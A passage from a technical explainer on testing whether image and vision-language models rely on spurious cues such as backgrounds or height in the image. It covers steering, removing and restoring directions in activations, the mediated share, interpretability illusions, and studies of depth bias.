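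In one experiment, the researchers trained three networks to distinguish cats from dogs. The first was trained on animals of all colours, the second on only dark cats and light dogs, and the third on only light cats and dark dogs. The second and third were right about 93% of the time on animals coloured like those in their training data, but only 46% and 48% on the opposite colours. When the researchers gradually darkened light cats, the average steepness was 0.0010 for the first network, 0.0025 for the second and 0.0041 for the third. Darkening light dogs gave 0.0009, 0.0034 and 0.0030. All three networks were tested with the same kind of edits, so artefacts are unlikely to explain why the two biased ones responded so much more.

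Penzel and colleagues measured only the classifier's output. Measuring the projection as well at each step would turn their procedure into a co-movement test, but the researcher should then keep the signs of the changes, since a projection and a readout can change equally steeply in opposite directions. The strength of an edit is only a setting in the editing program. The point at which the biased networks changed their answer shifted when the team varied a second setting, which controls how closely the result resembles the original. Measuring the brightness of the fur in each finished image would give a more meaningful scale. Artefacts may also grow with the strength of an edit, so a significant result doesn't by itself show that the network responded to fur colour.

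### When both follow the cue

Robot control closely matches the paired test, because a researcher can change the instruction and the image separately. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. They trained each model on two simulated tasks, each with a different camera viewpoint, then tested it with the instruction for one task and the viewpoint of the other. When the viewpoints differed most, the model π0 attempted the task that matched the viewpoint in 99% of these trials and never completed the one in the instruction.

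To look for the same preference inside a model, they averaged the final-layer activations that produce the robot's action. Let h be this activation in a crossed trial, c_task the average for training images with the same instruction, and c_cue the average for training images with the same viewpoint. Their *action margin* is

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two activations. A positive margin means that the activation is closer to the one that goes with the viewpoint. Across seven models and three sizes of viewpoint difference, models with larger margins followed the viewpoint more often, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

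This relationship is strong, but it was measured across models, not across images. The 21 points are not independent, since each model contributes three and several models share most of their design. The activations also come from the last stage before the action, where some agreement with behaviour is expected.

Gerigk and colleagues also projected two changes onto the direction that joins the two training averages. They produced one change by switching the instruction while keeping the image, and the other by switching the viewpoint while keeping the instruction. The instruction's share of the total is the *language share*. In the bird example, the equivalent share for the target is 0.2 / (0.2 + 1.5), or 12%, for the projection and 0.4 / (0.4 + 3.6), or 10%, for the readout.

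The evidence from segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, is less direct. Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, trained networks to label pixels in Waterbirds images as landbird, waterbird or background. After balanced training, the networks labelled 3.6% to 6.1% of bird pixels as the wrong kind of bird, depending on the network and training method. After training in which bird and background agreed 95% of the time, they did so for 10.0% to 12.6%. The proportion of bird pixels labelled as background rose much less, from 2.2–3.7% to 2.7–4.5%, so the networks still located the birds but misclassified them more often.

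The activations changed as well. Achara and colleagues averaged them over the bird's pixels alone and found that, after the skewed training, a probe could predict the scene from only a few components. This fits the idea that background information had leaked into the representation of the bird. But they didn't check whether the images with the most scene information were the ones with the wrong labels.

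They also replaced the background with a uniform colour. Networks from the skewed training still mislabelled more bird pixels than networks from the balanced training, even with the scene removed. Some of the errors may therefore come from poorer recognition of the birds themselves, or from the unfamiliar plain background. The results were less consistent in a second dataset, of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, where skewed training raised the overall proportion of swapped labels in six of the eight combinations of network and training method and lowered it in two.

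### When only the direction responds

Gerigk and colleagues then retrained their robot models with a penalty that made it harder to predict the task from the visual features. With the largest viewpoint difference, π0 stopped following the viewpoint altogether, and its success in crossed trials rose from 0% to 48%. Linear probes fitted afterwards could still identify the task from those features, so the retraining had not removed the viewpoint information.

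A model can also fail to use information about the target. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, used a driving simulator to make scenes that differ in only one way, such as which of a truck's blinkers is on. This is the reverse edit, which changes the property in question and keeps the surroundings. They asked small vision-language models about each scene and fitted linear probes to the last layer's activations at the end of the question, where the model starts its answer. The table gives accuracy for objects five metres away.

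| Model | Question | Model's answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Which blinker is on? | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | Which blinker is on? | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| VST-SFT | Which blinker is on? | 58.0% | 98.1% |
| InternVL3.5 | How many traffic barrels? | 74.2% | 96.1% |
| Ovis2.5 | Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 50.0% | 64.9% |

Theodoridis and colleagues distinguish "perceptual failure", in which a linear probe can't recover the relevant information from the last layer, from "cognitive failure", in which the probe can recover it but the model still answers wrongly. InternVL3.5 did no better than chance at telling left blinkers from right, although its activations separated the two almost perfectly.

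Accuracy can't establish that the direction moved while the readout stayed the same, because it depends only on the top-ranked answer. A model that always answered "left" would be correct half the time, even if its log-odds for "right" rose by 2 whenever the right blinker was on.

A follow-up analysis suggests that something like this happened in many cases. Theodoridis and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the models' scores for every word and word fragment in their vocabulary. The classifier often closed most of the gap by using words or fragments close in meaning to the possible answers, such as "tw" when the answer was "two". In these cases the output had changed with the scene, but not enough to put the right answer first. In other cases the classifier found nothing useful, and these are better candidates for a direction that moves without the output changing. Recording the change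 in log-odds for each pair of scenes would distinguish the two kinds of case more simply.

### When averaging hides a response

Vision models usually divide an image into patches and compute an activation for each. Researchers often average these into one activation before calculating a projection, which can hide a change that affects only a few patches. Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, measured how much information averaging loses. They drew a small coloured shape among 10 to 50 other objects and fitted probes to identify its colour and shape from the activations of SigLIP, a model that matches images with text.

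They made two sets of edits. One changed the small shape and swapped its properties with another object's, so that the overall mix of colours and shapes stayed the same. The other replaced the irrelevant objects. Their *nuisance-to-signal ratio* is

NSR = variance of the activation when irrelevant objects change / mean squared change when the small shape changes

For the average over all patches, the ratio was about 7 with 10 to 19 other objects and 15 with 40 or more. For a *foveated* probe, which learns to give more weight to the relevant patches, the ratio stayed near 0.3. The foveated probe classified both the original and the edited image correctly in 93.5% of pairs, compared with 3.5% for a probe on the patch average and 2.8% expected from guessing.

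Averaging over patches explains most of this. SigLIP divides the image into 729 patches, so an edit that affects four of them moves the average by only 4/729, or about 0.5%, of the typical change in those four. The irrelevant objects cover many more patches, so they move the average much further.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues compared probes and didn't test any of SigLIP's own answers, so their accuracies aren't evidence about a readout. But this kind of dilution could easily distort a co-movement test. If a bird fills a tenth of the patches, averaging shrinks the effect of swapping the bird to a tenth of the change in those patches, while a new background keeps nine tenths of its effect. A direction could then look more like a background direction than it would if the researcher projected only the bird's patches. An edit to a small cue, such as a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, might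 not seem to move the projection at all.

### A common cause

The main objection to the co-movement test is that the edit can move the projection and the readout through separate paths. Suppose a network represents the background in two unrelated parts of its activation. The researcher's direction lies in the first part, and the network computes its answer entirely from the second. Replacing water with forest shifts both parts, so the projection could still fall by 1.5 and the readout by 3.6. If both parts carry a little information about the bird, swapping the bird could still produce changes of 0.2 and 0.4. The projection and readout would also correlate across images, and both would move further under stronger edits. But deleting the first part would not change any of the network's answers.

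This kind of duplication is plausible, since water in a scene affects colour, texture and reflections. More images or better edits don't help, because every edit to the input affects both parts.

Gerigk and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about relying on internal measures. As an alternative to their retraining method, they penalised attention to the image when the robot models chose an action. They report that the penalty raised the language share above 90% in every model they evaluated. But π0 still followed the viewpoint in 68% of crossed trials, and a related model, π0.5, did so in 79%.

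Changing the activations directly gives stronger evidence. Theodoridis and colleagues added their probe directions to the models' activations while the models described a scene. InternVL3.5, which had done no better than chance on the blinker question, switched to the other blinker in 26 of the 31 cases where its original description had named the correct one. Its output can therefore respond to that direction. In DriveFusionQA, a model adapted for driving, a probe could read the number of pedestrians fairly well, but the same method changed the number in the model's description in only 3 of 38 cases.

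Even the successful cases don't show that the blinker in an ordinary image affects the description through that direction. The researchers tried several strengths and counted a success if any of them worked, and some may have changed the projection more than a real blinker does. A more direct test would be to edit the image, restore the projection to its original value inside the model, and check whether the original answer comes back.

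## Does the cue's effect pass through the direction?

An edit might change the projection and the readout through separate paths. To rule this out, the researcher has to change the projection inside the model, leave the rest of the activation alone, and let the remaining layers compute an answer.

There are three main ways to do this. In the table, h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the direction (with length one), and s is the projection of h onto v.

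| Intervention | New activation | What a change in the readout shows |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | h' = h + αv | The answer can depend on the direction |
| Removing | h' = h + (s_average − s)v | The answer needs the direction |
| Restoring | h' = h_edited + (s_original − s_edited)v | How much of an edit's effect the direction carries |

When adding, the researcher chooses the step size, α. Removing sets every image's projection to the average, so the direction no longer distinguishes one image from another. Some researchers set the projection to zero instead, but if it normally lies between 5 and 8, zero is outside the range the later layers normally receive. Restoring starts from the edited image and puts back the original image's projection. In a vision transformer, the researcher usually makes the change at every patch.

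### Adding: a sex direction in gorilla photographs

Adding a direction is often called steering. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) steers a model that recognises individual western lowland gorillas. The model converts each photograph into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers, and identifies a gorilla by finding the stored photographs with the most similar embeddings. It is a version of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision transformer, trained further to give photographs of the same gorilla similar embeddings. This further training used no labels for sex or age.

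The researchers fitted linear probes to distinguish adult males from adult females, and tested them on gorillas that weren't used to fit the probes or in the further training. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random photograph of one sex scores higher than a random photograph of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe on the best layer reached 0.91 for sex, and a similar probe that distinguished adults from younger gorillas reached 0.89. Probes fitted to just one photograph of each of the 46 training adults still separated the sexes well. So did probes on the original DINOv3, so the gorilla training didn't create the information about sex.

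To test whether the model used this information, they added the sex direction to the activations at layer 9 and ran the remaining layers. The model's answer was the most common gorilla among the five stored photographs closest to the steered one. With a step of 16, the answer switched from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex for 24% of the steered photographs. Steps along random directions caused this switch for fewer than 4%.

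A large enough step in any direction will disrupt a network, so the researchers also checked whether the steered embeddings still looked normal. They counted an embedding as degraded if it was farther from its nearest stored neighbour than 99% of the stored embeddings were from theirs. Fewer than 1% were degraded at a step of 16, but nearly all were at 64. Steering by age was less successful, because it had little effect until many embeddings were degraded.

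This is good evidence that the model's similarity rankings can depend on the sex direction. It is weaker evidence about ordinary identification, because the researchers excluded stored photographs of the same gorilla from the search and so tested only which *other* gorilla the model ranks as most similar. Without this exclusion, steering could not have changed the answer, because embeddings of the same gorilla are so close together. The direction also came from the weights of a logistic regression, which may differ from the pattern by which the activations encode sex. The difference of class means reached an AUROC of only 0.77.

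Steering also can't show which visual cue affects the activation along the direction, because it bypasses the image. To look for the cue, Nolting and colleagues used an attribution method, which traces a probe's output back to the pixels that contributed to it. In most photographs it highlighted the face and sex-related anatomy. In photographs of females nursing an infant, it often highlighted the infant as well. The infant is good evidence that the adult is female but a poor guide to which female she is, because she won't always have an infant with her.

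The attribution maps are only suggestive evidence because they explain the probe's output, not the model's choice of gorilla. The researchers also found that the maps for different test images were often nearly identical because the activations were so similar.

The order of the gorillas along the direction doesn't identify the cue either. Silverbacks (mature males with silver hair) were at one end, adult females at the other, and blackbacks (maturing males) in between. A direction that tracked body size or silver hair would probably produce much the same order. Nolting and colleagues see the order as a biological continuum, but they acknowledge that separating sex from such cues would require more detailed labels. In a smaller test on polar bears, the background was also a possible cue, because two of the zoos had only females. The sex probe still scored perfectly on a zoo left out of its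 training data, but that zoo contributed only two bears.

A researcher could settle the question about infants by removing the infant from photographs of nursing females and filling the gap, leaving the mother's face and visible body unchanged. A sham edit would remove and repaint a similar area of vegetation. If only the real edit moves the projection towards "male", the direction responds to infants. If the retrieved gorillas also shift towards males, and restoring the projection to its original value reverses the shift, the infant affects the model's answer through the direction. Filling the gap means inventing the part of the mother's chest that the infant hid, so it would also be worth pasting infants into photographs of males.

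### Removing: damage to the target

The usual way to test for a background shortcut is to fit a probe to the background, remove its direction, and see whether the model gets worse at classifying birds. But if bird and background are correlated in the data, the probe's direction will partly encode the bird, so removing it can hurt classification even if the model doesn't use the background.

This can mislead, as the two-number Waterbirds example shows. Suppose the model's readout is the first number, which tracks only the bird and is right 84% of the time. A linear discriminant probe for the background, fitted to the skewed data, has the direction (0.24, 0.97) instead of the correct (0, 1). Removing this direction changes the readout to 0.94 times the first number minus 0.24 times the second, and lowers its accuracy on the skewed data to 61%.

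The researcher would wrongly conclude that the original model had relied on the background. The altered model does rely on the background, however. Replacing forest with water now lowers its readout by 1.4, while replacing a landbird with a waterbird raises it by 1.9. With a balanced dataset, the probe's direction would be (0, 1), and removing that direction would leave the accuracy at 84%.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe for the cue can use the target even when the activations allow it to identify the cue perfectly without doing so. A probe trained to maximize the gap between the classes will give the target some weight if this widens the gap for the examples closest to the boundary.

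They also tested removal on text classifiers that couldn't have learned to use the nuisance cue, because each classifier's training examples all had the same value of it. They used a common method that repeatedly fits a probe to the cue and removes the probe's direction. This should have had no effect on the classifiers. But on the task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, with the presence of words such as "no" and "never" as the cue, accuracy fell to chance whenever the cue and label were correlated. On two tasks using tweets, it fell below 60%.

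Stopping the removal as soon as accuracy begins to drop doesn't solve the problem. On an artificial task where cue and label agreed 80% of the time, the classifier at that point depended on the cue more than it had before the removal. Changing the cue changed its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

These results undermine amnesic probing, which treats a loss of accuracy after removal as evidence that the model used the cue. Kumar and colleagues recommend first checking that a removal method doesn't make a clean classifier depend on the cue. For Waterbirds, one could train a network on birds that all appear on land, then apply the removal to it. Removing a single direction will usually do less damage than removing many, but in the two-number example removing one was enough to cause the problem.

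Darbinyan and colleagues had more success with images, using labels for both bird and background. They estimated how strongly each of the 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50's activation responded to the bird and to the background, and kept the 100 that responded most to the bird. This raised their probe's accuracy in the worst group from 60.2% to 67.7%. Then, with all four combinations of bird and background equally represented, they trained a linear transformation to split the activation into a part for the bird, a part for the background and a remainder. A probe on the bird part reached 78.7%. Keeping only that part's 20 main components raised this to 81.7%, close to the roughly 83% achieved with balanced backgrounds.

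So careful removal can leave most of the information about the target intact, but the removal needed balanced data. Simply discarding numbers that varied with the background made results worse in DINOv2, an earlier relative of DINOv3, probably because its individual numbers mix bird and background more thoroughly. These figures are all for probes, so they don't show what ResNet-50's or DINOv2's own readout needs.

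### When removal changes nothing

If removing the direction doesn't change the model's answer, the model may still be using the cue through other directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that some networks also have backup components that become active only when another part fails. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model can do without this direction, but not that it ignores the cue.

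A researcher can check the removal by fitting a new probe for the cue afterward. On the skewed Waterbirds data, this probe could score 95% even after perfect removal, because the type of bird predicts the background 95% of the time. The researcher should therefore fit and score the probe on balanced images, where perfect removal would reduce its accuracy to 50%. If the score is much higher, the cue is still available along other directions.

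Even then, the model may not be using it. *Representation Is Not Reliance*, which Gröbner, Arnold and Clement presented at an ICML workshop in 2026, shows this by comparing two models. One was trained on images with a shortcut, and an automated method identified the visual patterns that formed it. These patterns predicted the label in the biased images but lost their predictive value when the correlation changed.

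The researchers then used the same example images to look for the patterns in a model trained without the bias. The patterns were still separable in its activations and still occupied coherent regions of the image. They also predicted the label again when the researchers restored the biased mixture of images. Only the images had changed, so this result doesn't show that the model had started relying on the patterns. Reliance depends on how the model's later layers use them. To test it, the researchers weakened the patterns inside the network, which changed how much the predictions relied on them.

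The patterns were traceable through most of the network's layers and weakened only in the final stage, where the network combines information from different parts of the image. A cue can therefore remain easy to detect until very late in the network.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) also point out in *ICON Decomposition* that methods that test one concept at a time flag concepts that are merely correlated with the outcome or with each other. Removing a direction has a similar weakness when cues are correlated. In the two-number example, the discriminant probes for bird and background have a cosine of 0.86 when fitted to the skewed data, so removing either direction removes most of the other.

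### Restoring: the mediated share

Restoring avoids some of these problems because an actual edit determines the size of the change. In the background-swap example, replacing the water behind a waterbird with forest lowered the projection by 1.5 and the readout by 3.6, from 2.0 to −1.6. Suppose that the researcher now adds 1.5v to the activation of the forest image, which gives it the same projection as the water image, and the readout rises to 1.4. This leaves a change of −0.6 compared with the original. The *mediated share* is the fraction of the edit's effect that the restoration undoes:

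mediated share = 1 − (change after restoration / total change) = 1 − (−0.6 / −3.6) = 0.83

About 83% of the cue's effect passed through the direction. If the direction had been in an unused part of the activation, the readout would have stayed at −1.6 and this share would have been zero.

The restoration may also explain why the readout changed by 2.4 per unit of projection for the background edit but only 2.0 for the bird swap. The restoration raised the readout by 3.0 for a change of 1.5 in the projection, which is also 2.0 per unit. The background edit's extra 0.4 per unit may therefore come from the remaining 0.6 of its effect on the readout, which does not pass through the direction.

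### What the share assumes

The 83% is a share of the cue's effect only if the edit changed nothing else that affects the model's output. The researcher can correct for the effect of pasting by also restoring the projection for the sham edit, then subtracting the sham edit's results from the real edit's, both before and after restoration.

The calculation also assumes that effects along different directions add up. Suppose two directions both encode the background. If the answer changes only when both indicate forest, restoring either one undoes the whole change, and each has a share of 100%. If either one is enough to change the answer, restoring only one leaves the change in place, and each has a share of 0%. Restoring both together would reveal the second case.

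As a check, the researcher can also run the intervention in reverse, giving the original image's activation the projection of the edited image. If the later layers are linear, the readout will fall by exactly 3.0. If it falls by much more or less, the share depends on what else is in the activation, and the researcher should report both results. A restored activation also combines a forest scene with the projection of a lake. There may be no real image that produces this combination, so the later layers may respond to it in unusual ways.

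For many images, it is best to average the changes before dividing, because a few extreme shares can badly distort an average of shares. For example, if an edit lowers one image's readout by 0.1 and the restored readout is 0.1 above the original, that image's share is 200%.

If the later layers are linear, the share has a simple formula. Let d be the change that the edit makes to the activation, and let w be the weights with which the readout depends on the activation. Then

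mediated share = (v · d)(v · w) / (d · w)

The direction must therefore both change under the edit and affect the readout. In the simplest case, d and w lie along the same line, and the share is the square of the cosine between v and that line. A share of 83% then corresponds to a cosine of 0.91, or an angle of about 24 degrees. The missing 17% may come entirely from a small error in the researcher's direction rather than from a separate route for the background in the network.

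The formula also shows why the direction shouldn't come from the same edited pairs. If v points along the average change that the edit makes, restoring the component along v undoes all of that change, and the share is 100% whatever the network does. The test is informative when the researcher already had the direction, such as a supposed waterbird direction from a probe.

### Where in the image to restore

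Wang and Lu calculate a very similar share for locations in the image. At each layer, they replace the original image's activations at the cue's location with those from the matched version without the cue. Their measure, *withdrawability*, is the share of the effect of removing the cue that this replacement reproduces. Like the mediated share, it can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and they keep such values because they may show that an intervention reversed or amplified the effect.

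Replacing the activations at the cue's location worked well in early layers but not in later ones. Wang and Lu call the point where withdrawability drops and stays low "lock-in". They tested ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a dataset of cars with misleading backgrounds and nearby objects. Lock-in occurred in 86% to 93% of the image pairs, typically a little over halfway through the network. In most pairs, the difference between the two images had begun to spread beyond the cue's location by that point. This fits the evidence from segmentation that information about the scene can leak into the representation of the bird.

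Wang and Lu describe this as classifiers continuing to use a cue after its removal, which is easy to misunderstand because the network still receives the image with the cue, and its early layers process the cue as usual. Information about the cue persists because it has moved elsewhere in the activations before the researchers intervene. Removing the cue from the image itself would remove its entire effect.

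Some lock-in is also inevitable in a vision transformer. The standard design computes its prediction from the class token, a separate activation that has no location in the image. Wang and Lu never replace this token, so by the last layer, replacing the patches can't change the prediction. ResNet-50 averages over all locations before computing its prediction, so its lock-in rates of 91% on Waterbirds and 86% on UrbanCars are more informative.

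A test of a direction should restore the projection everywhere, including at the class token. Restoring it only at the background patches in a late layer might recover a small share of the effect, even if the direction carried all of it.

### Can restoration create the effect it measures?

A high share can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues show this with a toy network whose activation contains three numbers. For an input x, the activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is the third number plus twice the second, so it always equals x. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero.

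Suppose x is 1 for water and −1 for forest, and the direction being tested is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which excludes the third number. The projection is 0.71 for water and −0.71 for forest, so restoration adds 1.41v, or (1, 1, 0), to the forest activation. This changes (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, the same as for water. The mediated share is 100%, although the network normally computes its answer from the third number alone. The first number changed with the input and determined the size of the correction, which gave the second number a value it never normally has.

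Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 Small, a language model. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, which the model should complete with "Mary". They optimised a direction so that swapping projections onto it between two sentences, with the names in opposite orders, would make the model favour the wrong name. They did this both in the hidden activation of a layer that, according to earlier research, contributes almost nothing to this task, and in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

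The table shows how far each swap reduced the model's log-odds in favour of the right name. Above 100%, the average preference reverses.

| Where they swapped | Optimised direction | Direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activation | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The "disconnected part" is the part of the direction that the next stage of the computation doesn't use. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues counted only the later components most important to this task. In the hidden activation, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three swaps had large effects. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem because all the information at a given position in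 the text has to pass through it.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion is too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also argue that the illusions found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, though they say the examples have advanced the field.

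The toy network gives the objection some support. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its three numbers turns the illusory direction into the faithful one, so the distinction depends on how one describes the activation. They reply that in a real network, such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components. This seems a fair answer for GPT-2, where swapping one direction within the hidden activation produced an effect that swapping the whole activation did not.

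A direction from an ordinary probe is probably at less risk, because nobody has optimised it to change the answer. But it can still give weight to numbers that carry no information about the cue and only help cancel noise, like the heartbeat channel in the brain-recording example. If the later layers respond to those numbers, restoring the direction will change the readout through them. Before trusting a high share, a researcher should repeat the test without the disconnected part of the direction, and also restore the whole component that contains the direction. If the component carries little of the edit's effect, a large share for one direction inside it is suspect.

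## Do vision-language models mistake height in the image for distance?

In most photographs, farther objects appear higher up, so a model could answer many questions about distance by comparing heights. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) investigated whether vision-language models do this. They studied the vertical position of objects in images, used rendered scenes in which that position changes but the distance doesn't, and examined directions in the models' internal representations.

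### Why farther objects appear higher

Suppose a camera points horizontally from a height H above a flat floor. A point on the floor at distance Z appears below the horizon by

d = f × H / Z

where f is the camera's focal length, measured in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres up, a point 3 metres away appears 500 pixels below the horizon, and a point 6 metres away only 250 pixels below it. The farther point is therefore higher in the image.

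The rule that higher in the image means farther away holds for objects on the floor. Ceiling lamps follow the opposite rule, because the farther lamp is closer to the horizon and so lower in the image. A cup on a nearby shelf can also appear above a distant chair.

Min and colleagues sorted the distance questions in two existing benchmarks by comparing the vertical centres of the two objects. They called a question consistent if the farther object was higher in the image and a conflict if it was lower, and set aside pairs whose centres differed vertically by less than 5% of the image. In EmbSpatial-Bench, a set of questions about indoor scenes, 80.9% of the 1,206 distance questions were consistent and 10.7% were conflicts. In CV-Bench-3D, the figures were 60.5% and 10.8%. A rule that always called the higher object farther would get the order right in 88% of the remaining questions in the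 first benchmark and 85% in the second.

### Accuracy on photographs

Every model did worse on the conflict photographs:

| Model | EmbSpatial, consistent | EmbSpatial, conflict | CV-Bench-3D, consistent | CV-Bench-3D, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 63.5% | 34.9% | 93.1% | 75.4% |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0% | 27.1% | 74.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7% | 32.6% | 75.5% | 55.4% |
| RoboRefer-2B | 87.0% | 59.7% | 98.9% | 95.4% |
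| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3% | 41.7% | 98.1% | 90.8% |

RoboRefer is a version of NVILA-Lite-2B with further training on more than 20 million spatial examples, some of which included depth measurements.

The smallest gaps are uncertain because CV-Bench-3D has only 65 conflict photographs. Qwen3-VL-235B got six of them wrong, about five more than its error rate on consistent photographs would predict. The gaps on EmbSpatial-Bench are much too large to be noise, but conflict photographs may be harder for other reasons. For example, when the farther object is lower in the image, one of the two objects may be hanging, standing on furniture or partly hidden.

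Min and colleagues also trained the models in the table's first three rows on 80,000 to 2 million extra spatial questions, and report that the bias grows with the amount of training data. On EmbSpatial-Bench, the gap for Qwen2.5-VL-3B did widen, from 22.1 to 36.9 points, but the gaps for Molmo and NVILA peaked at intermediate amounts of training and were slightly smaller after 2 million questions than at the start.

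### SpatialTunnel

To separate height from distance, Min and colleagues rendered scenes of a square tunnel containing two objects, each at a fixed distance from the camera. They moved each object through 16 positions around the tunnel's floor, walls and ceiling, which changes its height in the image but not its distance. This gives 16 × 16 = 256 arrangements. They rendered each arrangement 12 times with random shapes, colours, sizes and lighting, giving 3,072 images.

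Each image came with four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the red cube is closer to the camera than the blue sphere. The correct answer was "yes" for two and "no" for the other two, so a bias toward "yes" does not raise the score. The score is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, with the probabilities of "yes" and "no" rescaled to sum to 1, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Consistent | Conflict |
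|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.776 | 0.360 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.565 | 0.487 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 0.504 | 0.471 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, 2 million extra questions | 0.875 | 0.749 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 0.816 | 0.770 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.948 | 0.880 |

If a model judged distance only by height in the image, its two scores would add up to 1. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's scores add up to 1.14, so it used little besides height. Its average score was only 0.07 above guessing, while height moved the score by 0.21 in either direction. Qwen3-VL-235B's average was 0.41 above guessing, and height moved its score by 0.03 in either direction.

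Height may affect Qwen3-VL-235B about half as much as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, although the large model's probabilities barely change with height. In log-odds, which suit a confident model better, the difference between the two average scores is 0.9 for the large model and 1.8 for the small one. These figures are approximate, since the log-odds of an average are not the average log-odds. Height seldom changes the large model's answer because the evidence for the true distance is much stronger.

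Min and colleagues also tested two commercial models from 2025, scoring only their final answers. In its default setting, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 67.3% of consistent questions and 55.2% of conflict questions. When it reasoned before answering, those figures rose to 98.0% and 92.2%. Gemini-2.5-Pro did slightly better on conflict questions (93.3%) than on consistent ones (90.5%), so models don't inevitably rely on height.

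### Object size

Nearer objects also tend to look larger. In a second version of the tunnel, Min and colleagues kept both distances fixed and enlarged the farther object in steps while shrinking the nearer one. Molmo's score fell from 0.609 when the farther object was smallest to 0.553 when it was largest. After training on 2 million extra questions, it fell from 0.888 to 0.643, so the training made Molmo better at judging distance but also more sensitive to size. RoboRefer's score fell less than the trained Molmo's, from 0.804 to 0.743.

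Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.507 and 0.515 at the two extremes. Size made little difference to its score, but both scores were near chance, so a small gap is a good sign only when the model is accurate.

Other studies have found that height in the image and relative size both affect how models judge depth. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) reports that models order objects by depth more accurately whenever either cue is available. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) tested eleven models on rendered scenes and found that misleading height hurt performance more than misleading size in eight of them. Height was also the more reliable cue in the real photographs they examined. The lower object was closer in 76.3% of pairs with a clear height difference, while the larger object was closer in 58.1% of pairs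 with a clear size difference.

Reading height straight off a picture can't explain all the difficulty that models have with depth. In *MindEdit-Bench* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), models are given photographs of a room and must work out where an object would be, relative to another, if it were moved, so no photograph shows the answer. Across 15 models, accuracy was 18.0% when the correct direction was left or right, but 7.4% when it was directly towards or away from the camera. With 14 to 16 options per question, 7.4% is close to guessing. Wrong answers were usually in a neighbouring direction, and models confused opposite directions less often than chance would predict. This suggests that they judge depth imprecisely rather than simply reversing near and far.

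### Comparing swapped questions

Min and colleagues then looked for directions inside the models. They asked each question twice about the same photograph, with the objects swapped: "Is A to the left or right of B?" and then "Is B to the left or right of A?" They took the activation at the end of each question, in one intermediate layer, and subtracted:

δ = h(swapped question) − h(original question)

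The photograph is the same both times, so subtracting should largely cancel whatever depends only on the photograph and leave the part of the activation that depends on the relation between the objects. The difference vectors cover six relations: left, right, above, below, far and close.

*Axis coherence* measures how well the difference vectors for one axis agree. For the distance axis, the researchers reverse the "close" vectors so that all of them should point towards "far", then average the cosine over every pair:

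coherence = average of cos(δᵢ, δⱼ) over all pairs i, j

Three vectors at angles of 0°, 60° and 120° have cosines of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which gives a coherence of 0.17.

The *vertical-distance entanglement index* measures whether "above" points the same way as "far". It uses the average difference vector for each relation:

index = ¼ × [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

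Suppose the average vector is (1, 0) for "above", (−1, 0) for "below", (0.6, 0.8) for "far" and (−0.6, −0.8) for "close". The cosine is 0.6 for "above" with "far" and "below" with "close", and −0.6 for "above" with "close" and "below" with "far". The index adds the first two cosines, subtracts the other two and divides by four, which gives 0.6. If "far" were (0, 1) and "close" were (0, −1), the index would be zero. In the models, opposite relations did point in nearly opposite directions, so the index is roughly the cosine between "above" and "far".

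The index was positive in every model:

| Extra training questions | Molmo-7B | NVILA-Lite-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.279 | 0.539 | 0.457 |
| 80,000 | 0.388 | 0.606 | 0.456 |
| 400,000 | 0.459 | 0.589 | 0.451 |
| 800,000 | 0.514 | 0.591 | 0.429 |
| 2 million | 0.474 | 0.550 | 0.472 |

Training raised the index considerably in Molmo and made little lasting difference in the others. RoboRefer's index was 0.362, well below that of the NVILA model it came from.

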